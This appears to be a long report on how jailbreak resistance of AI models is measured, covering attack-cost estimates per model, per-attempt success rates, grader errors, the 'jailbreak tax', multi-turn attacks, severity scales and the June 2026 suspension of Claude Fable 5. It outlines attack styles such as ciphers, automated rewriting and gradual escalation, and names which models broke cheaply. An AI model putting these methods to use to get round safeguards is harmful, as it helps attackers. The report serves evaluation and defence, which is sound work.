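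More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies concludes that safeguards improve mainly because companies invest in them, so testers have to measure each new model separately.

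### What a jailbreak costs

The cost of an attack is easier to compare across models than the hours one team spent on it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak in each of four leading models. Its researchers Timm and colleagues attacked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' APIs in June and July 2026.

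The testers assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known techniques. A program chose 1,000 combinations of techniques at random, and an experienced red teamer put together the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five subjects, with 72 requests each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on 8 requests in a subject. If it succeeded on at least 4, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and subject if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

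| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 2% of the random attacks on Gemini were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's. For Grok, the shares were 6% and 77%. An experienced attacker would therefore probably spend much less than the table shows. But the expert's attacks mostly worked best on the same subjects where random attacks often worked.

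The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled somebody who tests attacks one by one and stops at the first that works reliably. In simplified form, their estimate is

$$\text{cost} \approx c \times \bigl[8 + s\,(103-8)\bigr] \times \frac{1}{u} \times d$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of attacks that pass a quick screen of 8 attempts, and $u$ is the share that pass both the screen and a full check of 103 attempts. The factor $d$ raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other. Suppose, for example, that an attempt costs 5 cents, one attack in ten passes the screen, one in fifty passes both tests, and there are no near-copies. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per attack and tries fifty attacks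 to find one that passes both tests, which costs about $44. Without the screen, the same search would cost about $258.

By this method, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206, depending on the subject, and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581. The claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore holds only under the simpler calculation, though Grok costs less to break under both. Neither estimate includes the labour of building FAR.AI's software or the cost of replacing banned accounts.

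The figure of over $14,000 is a minimum price that Timm and colleagues calculated differently, from an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. For example, if none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. The minimum price applies to an attacker who keeps drawing from the same pool of attacks, so someone with a better method might pay less. The estimate is the same for both models, so it cannot show which is stronger.

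Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because these cost too much to run on such a large scale, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique of this type, which it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) report that an attack designed for a layered pipeline succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for standard attacks. The leaderboard therefore shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist a large set of fixed attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that they would resist a determined specialist. A later section covers other red-teaming of Fable 5.

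### Biology, grading errors and the proposed minimum standard

None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), misleadingly describes the $58 attack on Grok as extracting harmful information in every subject. But in the technical report, a jailbreak counts towards the $58 average if it is universal in any one subject.

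The result in biology, zero universal jailbreaks, fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that companies defend that subject best, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks because grading errors may have contributed to it. Timm and colleagues used an AI model to grade the answers and checked 600 of its grades against human labels. The grader wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, because the same method found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version.

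The zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models seem more reliable. People checked 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review. So the grader probably did not miss many successes against those companies' models.

Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on the same test. Under it, no known or easily discovered version of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They argue that every developer can meet the standard with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, including independent filters on prompts and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

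A public standard gives companies a reason to train against the listed techniques and little else. Revising the list regularly, as FAR.AI plans to do, should reduce that problem. Failing the standard would show that cheap, known attacks work on a model, but Timm and colleagues emphasise that passing would not show the model is secure. They also plan to test new models as companies release them. Until they do, the July results cannot be assumed to apply to the models that OpenAI and Google released in the autumn.

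### The chance of success per attempt

A third way to express effort is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes this figure for 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Many of the attacks it uses come from public red-teaming contests that it runs. In its November 2026 results, each attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra.

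That sounds low, but attackers can try again. The earlier calculation for fifty attempts follows a general formula, for $n$ independent attempts that each have the same chance $p$:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For 100 attempts at 1.4%, this is $1 - 0.986^{100}$, or about 76%. The table applies the same formula to three models that Gray Swan tested that month.

| Model | Chemical, 1 attempt | 10 independent attempts | 100 independent attempts |
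|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | Over 99% |

A single attempt is about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against Astra. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would probably succeed against either model, so the practical difference would be how many attempts the first success took. At a constant success rate, that is 71 attempts on average against Astra and about 18 against Neon.

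All three models did slightly worse on biological weapons, with rates of 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. FAR.AI found the opposite, that biology safeguards were harder to break than chemistry ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the two organisations tested different models with different requests. But the difference is a reason not to compare success rates across test sets.

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder to get answered than others. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success for 7% of requests and no chance for the other 93%. The average success rate is still 1.4% per attempt, but an attacker who tries one particular request 100 times has only about a 7% chance of getting an answer, instead of the 76% chance they would have if attempts were independent. Differences between attackers have the same effect, because a few skilled people may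 account for most of the successes.

Such differences always lower the chance below what the formula gives for the average rate. However, an attacker who learns from each refusal and improves the next prompt has a higher chance of success on each new attempt, and may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 suggests that the differences between participants are large. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, had any success, and they averaged 133 successful messages each. If every message had had the same independent chance of success, a person who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent over 1,200, but the totals do not show how many messages each person sent. If most people tried a few times and left, that alone could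 explain much of why so few succeeded.

Bans change the calculation because each failure can end the attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability $b$. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

$$P(\text{success before ban}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

With $p$ at 1.4% and $b$ at 10%, this is about 12%, whereas an attacker who could continue forever at the same rate would almost certainly succeed. An attacker with ten accounts would have about a 73% chance. The risk then depends mainly on how many accounts the attacker can open and what each one costs, which testers who never lose an account cannot measure. The contest participants' average of over 1,200 messages is probably far more than a company with working account monitoring would tolerate from a customer plainly attacking its model.

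### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

When an attack fails, it helps to know which safeguard stopped it. The model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the prompt or the answer. Both count as failed attacks, so a single success rate doesn't distinguish them.

This affects how to read the index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026. The index combines five evaluations, including one that tests whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' APIs, with whatever filters the developers run there. It ran open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own systems without safety classifiers.

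An open-weight model's score reflects only its own refusals, while a closed model's score can include blocks by outer filters. A closed model may therefore do better without having better refusal training. The comparison is still a fair guide to what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know which model has the better refusal training.

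Whether the model or a filter blocked an attack also affects how well the result applies to other interfaces. Trained refusals come with the model wherever the company offers it, but a filter may be missing from another interface. A strong filter can also hide the fact that the model itself refuses very little, in which case an attacker who gets past the filter meets almost no further resistance. To learn which safeguard blocked an attack, testers need the company to switch off the filter for a second run or disclose which safeguard acted on each request.

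A system can refuse or block harmless requests. Artificial Analysis includes such requests in its score because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. It gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests, so a cautious model can still rank above a more helpful one.

### Reporting, fixing and testing again

The final step is to tell the company which attacks worked and test its fix. Davies says his team has found, reported and helped fix a number of attacks with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers. Beaumont says the UK AI Security Institute's biosecurity red-teaming with the two companies found dozens of vulnerabilities. He gives no times or success rates, so the count doesn't show how strong the safeguards were afterwards.

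A good retest uses new variants of the reported attack instead of repeating the same prompt, to find out whether the company fixed the weakness or only blocked one example of it. Timm and colleagues likewise rebuilt public techniques in new forms instead of copying the prompts, because companies patch attacks that circulate widely. The retest should also include harmless requests, in case the fix works by making the system refuse far more requests overall.

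Timm and colleagues' results for two versions of Grok show that safeguards can improve in one subject without improving in others. In biology, the expert found 10 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the expert found a similar number or more against the newer version, so a retest limited to biology would have wrongly suggested that the problem was fixed.

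The record for OpenAI and Anthropic is more encouraging. FAR.AI reports in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with both companies to reduce the risks. In July 2026 the companies' newer models withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of repeated work on layered safeguards. That explanation seems plausible, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from outside testers' reports.

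Independent researchers often find it difficult to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that keep researchers from publishing their findings. Looking for harmful answers also violates the companies' usage policies, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has direct experience and an interest in better terms. If researchers can't publish, outsiders can't check whether a fix worked.

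Attackers also improve between tests. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team responds with more sophisticated attacks. A second test may therefore take less time even if the safeguards are no weaker. Testers can separate changes in the attacks from changes in the safeguards by running their old attacks on the new system and their new attacks on the old one, if the company still has the old system running.

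## Measuring whether a jailbroken answer is useful to an attacker

A model can answer a forbidden request without helping the attacker, because the answer may be too vague to act on, wrong, or available through a search engine. A tester who counts every answer as a success measures how often safeguards are bypassed, but in effect assumes that the next step toward harm, getting a useful answer, always succeeds. Measuring usefulness requires someone to judge how much an answer would help an attacker, and few people are qualified to do that for the most dangerous subjects.

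### From spotting refusals to scoring answers

The simplest automatic graders search an answer for words on a list. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) describes how researchers moved on to classifiers trained on toxic text, and then to large language models that read and judge both the request and the answer. The later graders are more accurate, but they still return only a yes or a no, so a few general remarks about poisons and complete instructions would both count as successful jailbreaks.

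Rubrics, which score an answer on several criteria, can distinguish a useful answer from one that merely doesn't refuse. StrongREJECT, an early example that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, scores whether the model refused and how specific and credible its answer is. An evasive answer gets a low score even if the model never refuses.

The right criteria for grading an answer depend on its subject. Jiang and colleagues point out that truthfulness matters for requests about violent crime but means little for those about hate speech. Their grader first sorts each exchange into one of 14 scenarios, then applies that scenario's criteria. If it finds a jailbreak, it scores the answer's authenticity, its specificity, the severity of the possible harm and the number of people it could affect. It weights these criteria by how experts ranked them.

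On the researchers' own test set, this grader's yes-or-no decisions achieved an F1 score of 0.917. F1 combines the share of real jailbreaks that the grader flags with the share of flagged answers that are real jailbreaks, and a perfect grader scores 1. But F1 doesn't measure whether the harm scores are right. A combined harm score also mixes usefulness with severity, so a vague answer about a weapon could score as high as a precise answer about a small fraud. To estimate $P(U\mid B)$, a tester needs to score the usefulness criteria separately.

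### Whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse

A grader without the right expertise can tell whether a laboratory procedure sounds plausible but not whether it would work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing jailbreaks on questions with known answers, such as school mathematics.

Models don't normally refuse such questions, so the researchers had to make them refuse. In some tests they gave the model a standing instruction to decline a topic, and in others they trained it to decline. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusal training. The strange wording alone might confuse a model, so they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model solved.

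They then jailbroke each model and marked its answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and $A_J$ is its accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered. $A_J$ therefore directly measures $P(U\mid B)$ for tasks where an answer is useful exactly when it is correct.

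Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks on five sets of questions. In the most damaging attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. This cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics from 94% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Some other attacks barely reduced accuracy. Simply countering the standing instruction with an opposite one restored full accuracy, so the attacks caused the loss, not the safeguard. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%.

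An attack's success rate gave little indication of how good the answers were. An attacker notices a refusal and can try again, but a novice may not notice a wrong answer. Ranking attacks by success rate would put one that always gets an answer, usually a wrong one, above one that works one time in five and leaves the model's accuracy intact, even though the second may be more dangerous.

If all jailbreaks lowered quality this much, developers could count the loss as an extra safeguard. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama lost about as much quality as smaller ones, which suggested that the protection might last. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in newer models. The team, from Anthropic, tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers who had attacked deployed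 safeguards. The questions came from five multiple-choice tests, mainly in biology, used as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker can therefore get more from a jailbroken new model than from an older model at full quality.

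The difference between the two studies may come from the kind of attack. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used, a cipher disguises the request, and the model has to decode it before answering. Stronger models decode better, so they lose less. When a second model rewrites the request, it may drop part of the original question, which even a stronger target can't recover. Neither team tested this explanation.

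Averaging the loss over all 28 jailbreaks can also mislead, because most of them rarely got past Anthropic's classifiers. Only the loss from those that do get past is relevant to $P(U\mid B)$. For the three models that the classifiers protect, Zhu and colleagues compared this loss with the average over all 28.

| Type of jailbreak | Exchanges the classifier let through | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
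| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The best attack that injects instructions | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to none | Varied widely |

So the strongest attack was also one of those that reduced the quality of the answers least. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit, should not assume that jailbreaks make a model much less capable. This conclusion is more credible because Anthropic would benefit from the opposite one.

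However, the researchers measured evasion on 25 forbidden biology requests and accuracy on different questions, from the multiple-choice tests. Evasion also means only that the classifier did not block the exchange, so an exchange in which the model itself refused could count as evasion. Multiplying the two columns would therefore not give the chance of a useful answer to a forbidden request.

Choosing the right option from a list is also easier than writing a procedure that works. The loss was larger on tests that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on the least demanding. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had to carry out a longer task by itself, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question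 and kept the best result. Without an answer key, a real attacker can't know which way worked best, so the loss in practice may be somewhat larger than the averages.

### The UK AI Security Institute's fraud study

To be useful to a criminal, an answer must be correct, suit the crime, and offer something the criminal could not easily get elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested this for fraud, with help from law-enforcement experts who know what fraudsters need. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) sets out the method, and UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* summarises the results.

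The researchers chose romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft because these crimes are common and damaging. Romance fraud costs people in the UK £106 million a year. For each crime, they imagined three types of offender: a person without technical skills, a technically skilled person and an organised group. They queried each model with a series of prompts that followed the stages of the crime.

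Graders scored the answers for actionability and information access, using six-point rubrics that the researchers had developed with the law-enforcement experts. Actionability is whether a criminal could use the material directly in a fraud attempt. Information access is whether the model gathered relevant information better than a basic web search would. The second score therefore measures uplift, but against an approximation of web search that experts calibrated rather than against people's actual searches.

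UK AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models. Of the answers, 32.5% scored above the low band for information access, but only 11.5% did so for actionability, which measures whether a criminal could use the material. Between 5% and 7% of answers looked ready to use or showed specialised insight.

Nearly all of those came from open-weight models whose safeguards somebody had weakened or removed. People share such "uncensored" models publicly. Closed models with safety training consistently refused harmful requests. Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts got more out of the models than asking openly, but still little usable help.

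UK AISI concludes that text-based models currently give fraudsters limited practical help. This fairly describes the average answer, but a criminal can choose which model to use. Suppose that every model received the same number of prompts, that 6% of all answers were in the most useful category, and that three of the fourteen models produced all of them. Then 28% of those three models' answers would be in that category, while a criminal who picked a model at random would get such an answer 6% of the time.

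The low scores also include both refusals and vague answers. A model that refuses every request could score the same as one that complies but gives only vague answers, so the 88.5% does not estimate how often an answer is useless once the safeguards have failed. The distinction hardly matters for a model's total risk, but it matters to a developer who wants to know what would happen if somebody found a better jailbreak.

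Larger models, newer versions and models with extended reasoning or web search gave no more harmful help than others. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that more capable models gave better answers after a jailbreak. But if a closed model refuses, the test can't measure how good its answer would have been. Fraud may also need less expertise than advanced biology, so a less capable model without safeguards may be enough. The study covered only text, and UK AISI notes that synthetic images, voices and video, which many newer frauds use, may help fraudsters more or less than text does.

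### How far to trust the grader

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but open-ended answers need a grader, a person or model that decides whether each answer counts as harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose experiments showed how poorly tests of single safeguards predict how a combined system performs, also closely examined their own grader, a language model that applied the StrongREJECT rubric.

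Alotaibi and Ahmed first checked whether the grader was consistent. Across 6,474 pairs of identical grading requests, its scores differed in 17.6% and its label changed between harmful and harmless in 4.7%. This happened even at the setting that should make a model's output least random. They therefore had it grade each answer five times and used the majority result.

A majority vote doesn't help when the grader declines to judge, which it did for 240 of 8,003 answers. Of these, 197 came from the genetic search, the more successful of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two main attacks, and a second grader from another developer judged 152 of those 197 to be successful attacks. The first grader probably declined because models with refusal training avoid the most harmful material. Counting these answers as failed attacks would have understated the genetic search's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points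 for every safeguard except the guard classifier, which had no ungraded answers.

One of the two researchers then labelled 618 answers by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The researcher labelled 494 answers as harmful, while the automated graders had labelled 402. If the human labels are correct, the graders caught 69% of the harmful answers. They probably caught a higher share across all answers, because most of the sample was difficult cases on which the grader had given inconsistent judgements or declined to judge. But the researcher also disagreed with 17 of 80 answers chosen at random from those on which all five automated judgements agreed. Repeating a judgement removes random variation but doesn't correct mistakes that a grader makes every time.

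The human labels are a weak standard because they came from a single annotator who was also an author, although the annotator gave the same label 93% of the time when judging 124 answers again. Substituting these labels raised attack success by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard, and did not change the main conclusion about whether safeguards share weaknesses. Errors of this size could still explain some of the small differences between safeguards.

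The effect of such errors on a published success rate depends on how often the attack really succeeds. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate $m$ and the corrected rate are

$$m = sp + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

FAR.AI's grader misses 23.6% of successes and wrongly counts 2.3% of failures as successes. At these error rates, a measured success rate of 50% means a true rate of about 64%, so the missed successes make a weak system look safer than it is. A measured rate of 3% means a true rate of only about 1%, because the wrongly counted failures make a strong system look less safe than it is.

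False alarms also accumulate when a test allows many attempts. Suppose a system never answers a certain request, and the grader wrongly flags 2.3% of its replies at random. After thirty attempts, there is about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm, which a tester who needs only one success would record as a breach. Having a person check each apparent success before it counts would prevent most of these errors.

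Later stages of the test can correct a grader's false alarms but not its misses. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 200 real bypasses, half of them useful, and a lax grader also counts 100 empty answers as successes. The measured bypass rate rises from 20% to 30%, and the share of counted answers that are useful falls from 50% to 33%. The product is still 10%, provided the tester judges usefulness on the same 300 answers. Multiplying the 30% by a 50% usefulness figure from another study would give 15%.

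An answer that the grader misses never reaches the next stage, so later stages can't correct the error. If the grader misses 31% of bypasses regardless of their quality, the final estimate of harm will be 31% too low. The estimate will be even lower if the grader tends to miss the most useful answers, which could easily happen if it refuses to judge dangerous material.

### Whole conversations instead of single prompts

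Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation by whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Counting refusals is an inadequate measure under this definition.

The company's clearest example is suicide. A model that refuses every question about it would do well on a refusal test but fail a person in crisis, who needs support and a route to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a similar point about biology and cybersecurity, that "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal". The model should help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details. A grader that checks only for refusals would mark such an answer as a failure, while one using a usefulness rubric could recognise that the dangerous part is missing.

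Anthropic recommends measuring false refusals alongside harmful compliance. The Artificial Analysis index covers both, but it doesn't measure how much a model's answers would help an attacker.

Anthropic criticises single-prompt tests because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard describes the company's alternative, in which a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each reply, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a relative, through questions that seem innocent individually but not together.

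Results from Cisco support this criticism. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was about 18% with single prompts and 73% with multiple turns. Rates against Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high rate with single prompts but the lowest of all with multiple turns, about 8%, so the type of test can change which model looks safest. Cisco sells security products and gains from alarming results. Its success rates also don't measure how useful the answers were.

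If one bad reply counts as a failure, longer conversations fail more often. When each reply independently has a 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn conversations fail. Testers who compare two models therefore need to give them conversations of similar length. The pass-or-fail grade also shows only whether the model said something it should not have, so someone still has to score how much the attacker gained.

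Anthropic recommends checking AI judges against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty. It warns that AI judges may give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from their own developer's models, and may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even when harmful instructions follow. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experience suggests that testers should also report how often the grader declined to judge and how they counted those cases.

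Some misuse would go unnoticed even if someone carefully read the whole conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines romance scams in which the model writes to the victim instead of advising the criminal. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims, then compared how well a model and a human operator built trust with people over seven days. They found that existing safeguards do not prevent this use because friendly, supportive conversation is harmless in isolation. A rubric for actionability might give each message the lowest score, since none contains instructions or fraudulent material. The messages help the scammer by gaining the victim's trust, which a researcher can measure only by studying the person who receives them.

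## Rating the severity of a jailbreak and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer must decide how urgently to fix it, and a government may have to decide whether to intervene. In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. The model went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks, although Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor.

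Software security has a common scale for rating the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a similar standard in AI. If nobody will ever fully solve a security problem, organisations need a shared way to describe severity so that they can deal with the worst cases first.

### What makes one jailbreak worse than another

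The severity of a jailbreak depends on how many kinds of harmful task it works on, how reliably it works, how much skill it takes to use, what it adds to the tools an attacker already has, and how long the developer needs to fix it. A rough formula shows how these combine:

$$\text{extra harm} \approx n \times t \times \Delta$$

Here $n$ is the number of times per day that attackers use the jailbreak, $t$ is the number of days until the developer fixes it, and $\Delta$ is the average uplift per use, measured in harm. If attackers use a well-known jailbreak 500 times a day for 10 days, and each use adds $20 of damage, the total is $100,000. If a single criminal group uses an obscure jailbreak once a day for 50 days, and each use adds $40,000, the total is $2 million. If $\Delta$ is zero, the jailbreak adds no harm however many people use it.

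Reliability affects this calculation in two ways. A jailbreak may work on only some attempts, which slows the attacker down. It may also produce answers that are mostly wrong. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws in a program and only 5 are real. A specialist can pick out the 5, but a novice may not be able to. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, therefore gives a lower score for capability gain when an attacker needs expertise to sort good outputs from bad.

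The draft also separates expertise in hacking from expertise in using language models. A jailbreak may take weeks of clever prompting and produce something any amateur could use, or it may work on the first try and produce something only a professional could use.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But some exploit a basic ability of the model and take much longer to patch, and Anthropic's draft lists this as a reason to raise a rating.

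Some scales leave out the comparison with other tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score out of 10 that combines the share of vendors affected ($V$), the share of models affected ($M$), the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique ($R$) and the average fidelity of the output ($F$):

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. Tested on the same set of vendors and models, a jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on the most capable model, would score 6.65. One that works perfectly on all ten models would score 10, even if an attacker could find all the information in the answers in a library. The score is useful for measuring how widespread a weakness is, but it doesn't estimate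 $\Delta$, which became the central question in the Fable 5 case.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.1 successors, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public. As a safety margin, Fable 5's safeguards blocked a wider range of harmless requests than those in any of the company's earlier launches.

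Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later reported the same result from FAR.AI's tests. Anthropic also said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

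On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that such a restriction can reach beyond people who log in to the product to cover a company's internal software that automatically sends requests to the model. It can also cover "deemed exports", which can occur when a foreign employee uses the model inside the United States.

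Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

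### What the bypass gave an attacker

Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. It got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It disclosed the exploit code in its post of 30 June.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could give the same help. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In its statement on the day of the directive, the company had already said other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

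If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had much to gain from this result. In its post, Anthropic doesn't say how many vulnerabilities there were, how many attempts each model needed, or whether the models received hints about where to look, which would have made the flaws much easier to find.

The comparison also couldn't show how much more the bypass might unlock. If the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were simple, as Anthropic says, a weak model and a fully unlocked Mythos 5 would both have found them.

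Anthropic classed the bypass as a minor jailbreak, which reaches only the safety margin or some ambiguous requests. The next category up, below a universal jailbreak, is a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Finding flaws that other models can also find fits the minor category. The exploit code is harder to place, because Anthropic's July list of restricted uses puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The safeguard therefore seems to have partly failed, even if the failure gave an attacker no advantage.

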